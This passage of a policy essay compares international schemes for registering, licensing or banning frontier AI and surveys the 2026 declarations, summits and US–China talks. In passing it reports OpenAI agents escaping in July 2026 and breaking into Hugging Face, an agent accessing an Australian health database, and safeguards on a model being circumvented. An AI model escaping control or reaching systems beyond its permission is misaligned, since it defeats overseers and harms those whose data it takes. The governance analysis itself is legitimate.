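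Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, proposed a stricter approach at the same meeting in September 2026. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* called for states to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to deploy, report all security incidents, and carry liability insurance. Bengio rejected the companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, calling the race "the product of choices".

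That remark also applies to More's view that nobody could prevent the rise of machine intelligence. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) warned that tunnel vision in predictions about technology can make one future seem unavoidable. They were replying to Joy's pessimism, but the warning applies equally to people who assume that a ban is impossible because AI will advance whatever governments do.

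States might sign a licensing treaty precisely because they expect it to stop nothing, which is a harder objection for supporters of licensing to answer. An applicant may have spent billions of dollars before it applies, and its government may fear that a foreign rival will get approval first. Under that pressure, officials might never refuse a licence. They would also have little firm evidence for a refusal. Scholefield and colleagues report that changing a test's wording can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The British government's AI safety institute has acknowledged that such tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

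With evidence this poor, the outcome of a licence application depends on who bears the burden of proof. If officials must prove that a model is dangerous, most applications will succeed. The researcher Luca Righetti has suggested designing tests clear enough to justify stopping a project, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. If developers must prove that a model is safe, as Bengio proposes, an honest authority might have to reject every application for the most capable models. States would probably sign a licensing treaty before a prohibition, as the political argument for licensing holds, but the treaty would lose some of its appeal if it put the burden of proof on developers.

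### Where the two positions meet

Licensing and prohibition can amount to the same policy, since an authority can refuse every licence and a ban can end when developers meet stated conditions. Bengio has supported both. In the speech in which he called for licensing, he also asked states to agree that no company or country should develop AI that could cause large-scale harm, and he has joined the call to ban the development of superintelligence. These positions are consistent if the authority licenses only the models it can show to be controllable.

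Several draft agreements combine regulated development with prohibition. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that would ban development above an "unacceptable" level of risk "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". Below that level, an international laboratory would develop the riskier systems. Another proposal, by Tolga Bilge, would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and forbid it above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

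The same equipment could enforce either licensing or a ban. Keep the Future Human proposes that any tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second, or roughly 1,000 H100 chips at peak speed, should need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. This would be a licensing regime, but it would become a ban, without any change to the chips, if the governor stopped granting permission to anyone.

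The remaining disagreement is mostly about what should happen while the evidence is unclear. Under MIRI's draft, a deadlock between the United States and China prolongs the halt. Under licensing, the result depends on how the rules are written. A developer has to wait if its application lapses when officials cannot agree, but can start training if the application is approved automatically after a deadline, which a government worried about its companies might insist on.

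## How a shared registration and licensing regime would work

Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith proposed an international organisation to regulate AI in 2018, before frontier models were a political issue. Since 2023 other researchers have worked out what such a body might do and how it would share the work with national regulators. Their designs range from a set of linked national registers to a treaty that could halt a training run. In all of these designs, national authorities would handle most dealings with companies. They differ mainly in what the international part adds and what happens to states that stay out.

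### Linked national registers

*It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly, 2023) makes the least demanding proposal. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a longer study that Hadfield co-wrote, describes the registration procedure.

A company planning to train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP on 25,000 H100 chips could do so without telling anyone. Before releasing the model publicly, it would file a description with the national authority, including the results of any safety tests it had run. It would not have to run particular tests or hand over the model or its training data. The authority would give the model an identifier and list it on a public website, where customers could confirm that the model was registered but learn nothing else about it. The company would confirm or correct its entry twice a year.

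McKernon and colleagues leave licensing out of their proposed register because they think safety tests and security standards are too immature for a regulator to enforce with confidence. They deny that the register is a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they would require some tests for registration once good ones exist. If models also had to pass those tests, the register would become a licensing scheme.

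A company that filed false information could lose its registration, and with it the right to deploy the model. McKernon and colleagues would add fines based on a company's turnover, but see little point in prosecuting members of the public who use an unregistered chatbot.

The scheme could become international in stages. Countries would first ask for the same information, then accept each other's registrations, and perhaps eventually share one register. McKernon and colleagues prefer to start with national registers because a national government can enforce the rules. However, they would require companies to file only when they plan to deploy a model publicly, so a company that used a powerful model only for its own research might never have to register it.

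### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose what they call jurisdictional certification, in which an International AI Organization would certify states and national regulators would oversee companies. Aviation has a similar system, in which a United Nations agency audits each country's safety oversight and the United States can ban airlines from countries that fall short.

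To be certified, a state might have to require three kinds of licence: one for operating a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, one for any company that trains large models, and one for each model above a compute threshold (Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP). Before training such a model, the company would tell the national regulator how it planned to train it, on what data and on which hardware. The company or outside testers would assess the risks, and the regulator would be able to check that the training took place on the declared chips. The regulator would also set conditions for release, such as protection against copying the model or retraining it for forbidden purposes.

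If the regulator refused the company's request, no licensed data centre could legally supply the computing power, and any that did could lose its licence. The company could not appeal to the international organisation, whose job would be to judge whether the state had adopted the agreed rules and could enforce them.

The organisation could withhold certification from a state that failed this test, and other states would impose the penalties. They could refuse to export advanced chips to the uncertified state and ban imports of any product whose supply chain included its AI. Read literally, the import ban would cover a car designed with the help of such a model, although a customs officer could not tell that from looking at the car.

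In a stricter version, a state would have to adopt these trade bans to be certified itself. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally hurts the punisher too, so each government would rather another did it. Under the stricter version, a government that kept trading with the offender would risk losing its own certification. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a country with a very large market left, other states might drop the bans rather than lose its trade, and the scheme could collapse.

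Small states may not be able to afford a regulator with the necessary skills. The organisation could monitor companies for these states, which would keep the power to penalise the companies. Outside monitoring might also be more convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared its inspections to those of a lift company, since people would have less faith in a notice saying that the building's owner had checked the lift.

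Trager and colleagues leave open who would run the organisation. It could be part of the UN or an independent non-profit, and it could reserve board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They suggest that a small group of states could begin without waiting for the rest.

### A treaty with a duty to pause

After reviewing other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues recommended what they call a conditional treaty, which would allow development above a compute threshold only if the model met certain conditions. Government AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities, would set the threshold and judge whether a model met the conditions.

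A company that rented its chips would first have to identify itself to the cloud provider, which would report how much computation the company used. Accredited private auditors would examine the company's security and risk management. A public institute would test the model during training, at intervals it chose. The institute's staff would have access to some or all of the model's inner workings. If the institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make sure that development stopped.

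That duty is the main difference between the conditional treaty and jurisdictional certification. Under certification, the national regulator decides under national law, and the state risks losing its certification if its system is too lax. A government bound by the conditional treaty would break international law if it ignored its institute's finding about a single model.

The proposal is less clear about doubtful cases. Institutes should be "convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the proposal requires a pause only if they determine that it does. With current tests, an institute might often be unable to reach either conclusion. Institutes could ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a set level. American nuclear regulators have such a level for reactors, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is no accepted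 way to calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model.

An institute would probably get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the members would have to accept each other's results. Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. The two countries would therefore have to trust tests of each other's models that they could not repeat themselves.

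The institutes would also need much more money. According to *Check Before Launch*, a 2026 paper by the American think tank Third Way, the US government's testing centre has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models reliably, and companies can withdraw from its voluntary scheme whenever they like. The paper also describes how the government blocked access to a model without a licensing procedure. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide, after another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. Third Way points out that the government had not systematically determined that Fable 5 was riskier than other models.

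### Access to chips in return for oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a regime that borrows from the rules on nuclear energy. It would combine national licensing, an international agency and an agreement on chip exports, each introduced gradually.

A company planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP would at first only have to notify its government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval to start. Large data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips, so that nobody could secretly carry out a large run. Independent testers would examine the model during and after training, and the regulator would decide whether the company could release it. Instead of refusing, the regulator could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training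 on different data. A company planning a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold, would not have to notify anyone before it started, but its model would still be tested before release.

An International AI Agency would align national rules and help countries share the benefits of AI. Unlike the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose, it would monitor individual companies and data centres, first remotely and perhaps later with its own inspectors. Belfield describes this as a difference of degree, since an agency can combine the two approaches.

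The Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to accept this monitoring. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if the agency found it was following the rules. This follows the model of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the agreement could work with few active members, because the essential suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling would not help a state for long, since new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The restrictions would apply to fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips, so most of the electronics trade would be unaffected.

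In 2024, Belfield expected the agency to begin with American allies and without China. American export controls already denied China the best chips, and the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access. Belfield says the case for the proposal would be much weaker if better algorithms reduced the computation needed for frontier training, or if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

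### The designs compared

| | Linked registers | Jurisdictional certification | Conditional treaty | Agency and chips agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Public release of large models | Models above about 10^24 FLOP, their developers and large data centres | Models above a threshold set by safety institutes | Training above 10^26 FLOP, release of models and exports of the best chips |
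| Who can refuse | Nobody at filing, but the authority can later remove a model | National regulators refuse companies; the organisation refuses states | Safety institutes, whose findings oblige the state to act | National regulators refuse companies; the agency's findings decide which states get chips |
| What rivals could learn | Whether a model is on the register | Shared standards and some of the knowledge behind them | Other countries' test results | How large data centres use chips, and what inspectors see |
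| Incentive to join | One filing could serve several markets | Access to members' markets and possibly chips | Lower risk, perhaps with trade or shared benefits | Access to the best chips |
| Research | Left out | Left out below the threshold | Left out below the threshold | Left out below the threshold |
| Military use | Not settled | Left out | Included if possible | Not settled |
| Open-weight models | Included, but copies are hard to withdraw | The regulator could forbid release, but not recall copies | Tests come before release, but nobody can recall copies | The regulator could forbid release, but not recall copies |

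The designs all apply to models or large training runs, and none would require a researcher to report a better training method. They therefore avoid the difficulties of controlling ideas that MIRI's draft treaty would face, but they also would not slow the algorithmic improvements that make compute thresholds less useful.

Trager and colleagues exclude AI that the state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. They argue that private companies lead AI development, that the serious risks will probably appear in civilian models first, and that military arms control would take longer. The exclusion creates a loophole, because a government could take over a project that its own regulator would have refused. Negotiators would find the exclusion hard to remove. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exclusions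 for defence and national security recur in countries' AI rules, and that governments often regulate such work through documents they do not publish. GPPi expects the national-security exemption in the Council of Europe's treaty to weaken that agreement. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally include military models in their treaty, but governments would then have to let auditors into some of their most secret projects.

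### A developer in a state that stays out

Suppose the company planning the 9 × 10^25 FLOP run is in a country that has joined neither scheme, and it hopes to sell its model abroad.

Suppose that members of a jurisdictional certification regime ban imports but have not restricted chip exports. The company buys its chips, trains the model and releases it at home without a licence. But certified states refuse the model, and may also refuse goods that other firms in the company's country designed with it. Those firms then have a reason to press their government to join. If the government joins, the company must apply for licences, and the international organisation can monitor the company if the country has no regulator. The ban would matter much less to a company with enough customers at home or a contract with its own army, and a company that offered its model as a free download would have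 no sales to lose.

The Secure Chips Agreement would make it hard for the company to train its model, because the agreement restricts chip exports to the company's whole country, even for training runs below 10^26 FLOP like this one. The company might rent computing power in a member state, where the data centre would be subject to that state's rules. If it managed to train the model, the agreement would not stop it from selling abroad, although regulators in member states could still require tests.

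The agreement would cover only the most advanced chips, and the H100 dates from 2022. If H100s were no longer restricted, the company could import all it needed and train the model as planned. Belfield argues that old chips soon become uncompetitive, which is true for a company that wants to lead the industry. That is less reassuring to a regulator, because a model can be dangerous without being the best.

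An import ban therefore works best against developers that need foreign customers, and a chip ban against those that need foreign hardware. Trager and colleagues would let members use both bans and suggest that certification could require them to.

### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

A common objection is that licensing would entrench the companies that already lead the industry. A large company can spread the cost of lawyers, tests and security over billions of dollars in sales, but a start-up has to pay for them before it has sold anything. The leaders also have most of the expertise that regulators need, so they would help to write the standards that their future competitors must meet. The proposals already have some industry input. Two of the jurisdictional certification paper's twelve authors worked for Microsoft, though the paper states that it does not necessarily represent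 their employers' views.

Belfield answers that only a handful of companies can afford frontier training anyway. They do it once or twice a year, and compliance would cost a small fraction of what they spend on a training run. Start-ups and universities training models below the threshold would be exempt from most of the rules.

The strength of this answer depends on the threshold. A company with 1,000 H100 chips, working at half their peak speed, would need more than six years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only about 23 days to reach the 10^24 suggested by Trager and colleagues. At the 2025 price in MIRI's draft, those chips would cost about $30 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Trager and colleagues say regulators should adjust the threshold over time. Raising it would spare more small companies but also exempt more capable models.

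*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That would exempt a small company even if it trained a large model. It would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model, unless the law covered it some other way.

McKernon and colleagues try to keep the burden low by asking only for information that developers already have. This is the most convincing of the answers, because filling in a form takes little effort and officials cannot use it to keep a newcomer out. A licensing authority needs other protections against capture by the industry. Trager and colleagues describe the Forest Stewardship Council as one possible model. It certifies timber and gives environmental, social and economic interests equal votes in its governing assembly.

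Belfield shows that licensing would exclude few companies that could afford the chips, but accepts part of the objection. A newcomer that raised the money would still need official approval for its training run, and its country would need the agency's approval to import the chips. If officials were slow or favoured companies they knew, the leading companies would gain from the delay. Published criteria and deadlines could reduce that risk, and would be an improvement on orders like the one against Fable 5.

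### Would regulators become a target for theft?

A register of frontier models would be valuable to spies and criminals. McKernon and colleagues accept that it could reveal where a company keeps its hardware, who has access to a model, how the company trained it and which dangerous abilities it has. Publishing such details could also encourage competitors to race each other.

The main way to protect a register against theft is to collect less information. The authority would not hold the models, so a thief who broke into the register could not run or copy them. It would still have to guard the confidential entries against physical and computer attacks. Separate national registers would limit the damage from any one break-in, but countries would lose that advantage if they later merged their registers.

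Even a description of a training method can be valuable to a rival. Suppose a company finds a method that cuts the computation needed for training to a tenth. A rival that learned the method could use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the equivalent of a model that would otherwise take 9 × 10^25, without stealing the model itself. Trager and colleagues use a tenfold improvement as an example of knowledge that a state might not want to share with an international regulator.

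Trager and colleagues would keep most such secrets within each country by having national regulators inspect companies. The international organisation would still need to know enough to set sensible standards, and its staff might leak secrets. They point to the precautions that the IAEA takes with intelligence from governments, such as showing it to very few people and punishing breaches of confidence. In some cases officials could also use less sensitive facts. For example, they could estimate how efficiently a model was trained from the amount of computation used and the model's performance on standard tests, without seeing the algorithm.

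Belfield's agency would begin with remote monitoring that shows whether chips are in use but not what they are computing. Any later inspections could be limited to randomly chosen chips, to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The conditional treaty would expose more, because its testers would need access to a model's inner workings. Scholefield and colleagues would give the most sensitive tests to public bodies whose staff have security clearance.

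These precautions would make theft harder, but they would also give other states less evidence that a regulator was doing its job. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a safety standard without revealing the research behind it, but concede that other governments might find the recommendation less persuasive. A government that suspected a rival of using safety rules to hold back other countries' companies would have particular reason to reject the rival's recommendation.

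## The case for small agreements first, and what governments have signed

Supporters of small agreements think a worldwide licensing treaty is out of reach for now, and a prohibition even further off. They want states to start with a few rules that no government has a strong reason to refuse, such as warning each other about serious accidents, and use the experience to negotiate stricter ones. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and their break-in at Hugging Face, prompted much of the diplomacy that autumn.

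### How a small agreement might lead to a larger one

Speaking to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, Xinhua reported. He also proposed a system for notifying other countries of AI incidents that matter to global security.

Governments would give up very little under a ban of this kind, because the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already forbids its parties to develop such weapons. Most of the new work would fall to AI companies, which would have to stop their models from helping terrorists, and to the officials who checked them. Officials in different countries could compare their findings only if they used the same tests and trusted each other's results. A shared licensing regime would need this too, so states could build on the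 work done for the narrow ban if they later wanted a broader agreement.

Incident reporting has support from people with very different views on regulation. Yoshua Bengio, who wants states to license frontier AI, asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman asked for fast, accurate reporting and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries do not control the technology. He suggested requiring companies to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

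Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains why reporting might lead to further agreements. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on the agenda for talks between China and the United States, argues that without reports there is no record of past cases, and without that record nobody can learn how the risks develop or control them. The two countries would also have to settle what counts as a major risk or a severe loss of control, and negotiators would need those definitions for almost any stricter rule.

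Reporting could also create demand for registration. Suppose Washington warned Beijing that an American model had escaped. Chinese officials would want to know what the model could do, what hardware it needed and whether copies might be running in Chinese data centres. The American government could answer quickly only if it already had that information, and a register would be the simplest way to keep it on hand.

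Some supporters, including Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes. Otherwise, officials who have never spoken to each other would have to decide during an emergency whether a warning was honest.

Small agreements could grow in these ways, but they may not. A government might accept incident reporting because it expects nothing stricter to follow. The agreements governments have already signed are the best available evidence of whether small agreements lead to stricter ones.

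### Two declarations, seven weeks apart

In the autumn of 2026 two groups of governments issued declarations on frontier models without waiting for the United States or China. The President of the Republic of Finland published the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, on 21 September. The president of the European Commission signed it, as did leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The list published that day did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India, but it remained open to other leaders.

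The second was the Paris Call, agreed at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents it as a way to put existing priorities into practice, and cites the September declaration among the work it builds on. Published lists of signatories differ. The latest official list is in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November:

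- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six states and ten companies as signatories. The list includes the Japanese company Sakana AI but not Japan, Sierra Leone or Britain. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. Nor did China, Google or Meta.

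Both declarations are political promises without legal force, and neither requires registration or a licence. Differences in their wording matter to the dispute over small agreements.

| | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" | Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
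| International machinery | Asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification | Signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help |
| Shutting models down | Not covered | Developers will be able to stop models they control, including during training and internal use |
| Company signatures | None | Nine |

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which helped to launch the red lines campaign, said that the Paris Call lacked teeth. Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. In the text, developers promise to support outside evaluation only as far as this is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise by carrying on as before.

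The wider objection is that weak texts replace strong ones. A government that has signed a declaration can tell voters it has acted, and a company can cite its signature when legislators propose a law. Later negotiators may also start from the weak wording because everyone has already accepted it. Some evidence for this objection is that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway all called for mandatory testing in September 2026, then signed the softer text in November.

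However, the five governments did not withdraw their earlier request, and they gained something by compromising. In September, governments were telling companies what to do, which required little of the governments themselves. In Paris, nine companies accepted commitments of their own, and the promise about shutdown covers training and internal use, the stages that regulators find hardest to observe. Britain, France and Japan, which had not signed in September, also joined. The objection would be stronger if the five governments had dropped a binding text they were close to adopting, but there is little sign that they were close to one.

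The Paris signatories also promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, agree on how to classify incidents, and give whistleblowers confidential channels. Outsiders could check in a year or two whether they have done so. If shared test results and incident categories have appeared by then, CeSIA's criticism will look less serious.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

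The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence was the first treaty devoted to AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China and Russia took no part in drafting it.

A state that signs the convention must also ratify it before being bound to carry it out. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it.

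A party must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must have procedures to assess and reduce risks, offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated, and provide for independent oversight. Under Article 16 it must also consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, though it can comply by deciding that no ban is needed.

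The convention does not require anyone to register a model or apply for a licence. It also exempts defence, national security and most systems still in development, which excludes much of what a licensing treaty would cover. A company could train a frontier model and use it for internal research without being subject to most of the convention's provisions.

The convention shows that states can negotiate a binding text on AI, but it is a poor example of the very narrow, verifiable agreements Amodei recommends. It covers a great deal and lets each party decide most of how to implement it, so other states can't easily judge whether a party is complying.

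### The summits since Bletchley

International summits have produced declarations that are easier to join than a treaty. The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that frontier models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised to work together to understand the risks but accepted no specific limits.

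At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This resembles a licence condition, except that each company sets the level and decides whether it has complied.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused more on the benefits of AI. About 60 countries, including China, signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The hosts of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 concentrated on wider access to AI and its use in development. None of these meetings created a duty to register models or obtain a licence.

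Small promises have not grown steadily into larger ones. The most specific promise about stopping development came from companies in 2024, and in 2025 the United States rejected a statement that would have imposed no legal duties on it. But the summits did leave some useful institutions behind. Several governments set up institutes to test frontier models, and these institutes formed a network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories of the 2026 Paris Call look to that network to make evaluation methods and results more comparable between countries. Supporters of small agreements hoped early cooperation would produce shared testing methods.

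### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created two bodies for AI in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which summarises research without recommending particular policies. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and other participants exchange views. The Assembly planned the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI, and neither can require a state or a company to register anything.

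The panel can still help countries without AI companies or testing institutes. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review from New York University, notes that the panel published an account of the July escape just as the General Assembly opened in September. Governments could read about an American company's accident in a document that neither the company nor the American government had written.

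Interest in AI had grown quickly by then. According to the same review, 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's general debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

The Security Council meeting at which Amodei spoke took place during the same session. France used its presidency of the Council to arrange the meeting, the first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

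The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, so in principle it could order states to register or license frontier models. The September meeting was only a briefing, and governments signed nothing and took on no new obligations. Any of the five permanent members could veto a binding resolution, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

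### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have dealt with AI mostly in direct talks. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI came up again in trade negotiations under President Donald Trump. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports, citing China's commerce ministry, that the two sides held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States that September.

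Xi then visited Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that the countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

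CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses the term for all AI, so an American official who mentions a dialogue on super intelligence means talks about AI in general, not talks about banning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

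The incident channel has two members and involves no registration or licensing. It is unclear how much it obliges them to do. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two governments to settle which events they must report, how quickly, what information they must share, and what happens if one fails to report. Until they do, either could stay silent about an accident and deny that it had broken any promise.

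Some officials wanted the talks to cover more than accidents that have already happened. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include methods of testing advanced models. This would extend the talks to checks before a model's release, when a licensing system would also operate.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Chinese account from Xinhua, does not mention guardrails. In it, Xi calls for closer communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human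 control. Trump proposes cooperation on "super intelligence", while Xi speaks of "artificial intelligence".

Bessent gave a more specific version the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would apply to a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Xinhua's account does not mention military AI at all. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

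It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November, after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. In it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step, but notes that an incident channel works only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

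Supporters of small agreements see the talks between Washington and Beijing as the most important test, because the leading frontier developers are in those two countries. So far the two governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. They have not published a common definition of an incident, which the next step would require at a minimum.

### China's proposal for a world AI body

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was willing to continue talks with Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for negotiations. He was answering a question about whether the talks would be a sufficient framework for global governance (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

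In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the government hoped to base in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a way to coordinate development, technical standards and national rules, and to help poorer countries gain access to AI. It would not have licensed models. The September Call for Control asked governments to explore an institution that could help verify compliance and convene states when models crossed a capability threshold.

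Beijing objects to coalitions that leave it out. Before the Shenzhen meeting, a reporter asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. The foreign ministry replied that countries should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*).

A small group of like-minded states can move faster, but their agreement may not grow into a global one, because a country that had no part in writing the rules may refuse to adopt them later. The Call for Control reduces that risk by staying open to new signatories and directing its third request to all UN members. A supply-chain agreement among ten countries increases the risk if China sees the agreement as an attempt to cut off its access to the technology.

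### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

The last of the autumn's meetings was a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. At its close on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that he wanted the framework to be globally inclusive.

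Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, in which the summit appealed to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua reports no duty in it to register or license models. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country access to a basic level of computing power, and called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

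The proposal for shared chips suggests a bargain that the leading AI countries have mostly neglected, in which countries that join a licensing treaty also get computing power and help with testing. Without these benefits, a country with no frontier developer has little to gain from a treaty except protection from accidents caused by others. With them, its government would have a reason to join early. The pools of chips would need an owner, a budget and rules about who could use them, and a body that managed those rules would already be keeping a small register of computing projects.

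Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, and a framework would have to add a lot to the existing agreements. None of those signed by early December 2026 obliges the company planning to train a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP to tell a foreign government about the run. If the company had signed the Paris Call, it would have promised to be able to stop the training, but the text gives no authority the power to order it to stop. If the company were American or Chinese, its government might use the new channel to warn the other government after a serious accident. For a foreign regulator to learn of the run before it started, states would have to agree on a reporting threshold, what the company must disclose, and who may see the disclosure.

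## The case against a global regime

Opponents of an international AI authority would let each state make its own rules or none. The US government is among them, and because several of the leading frontier developers are American, most global schemes could have little to govern if the US stayed out. Russia also rejects supranational control, but on narrower grounds.

### What Washington and Moscow object to

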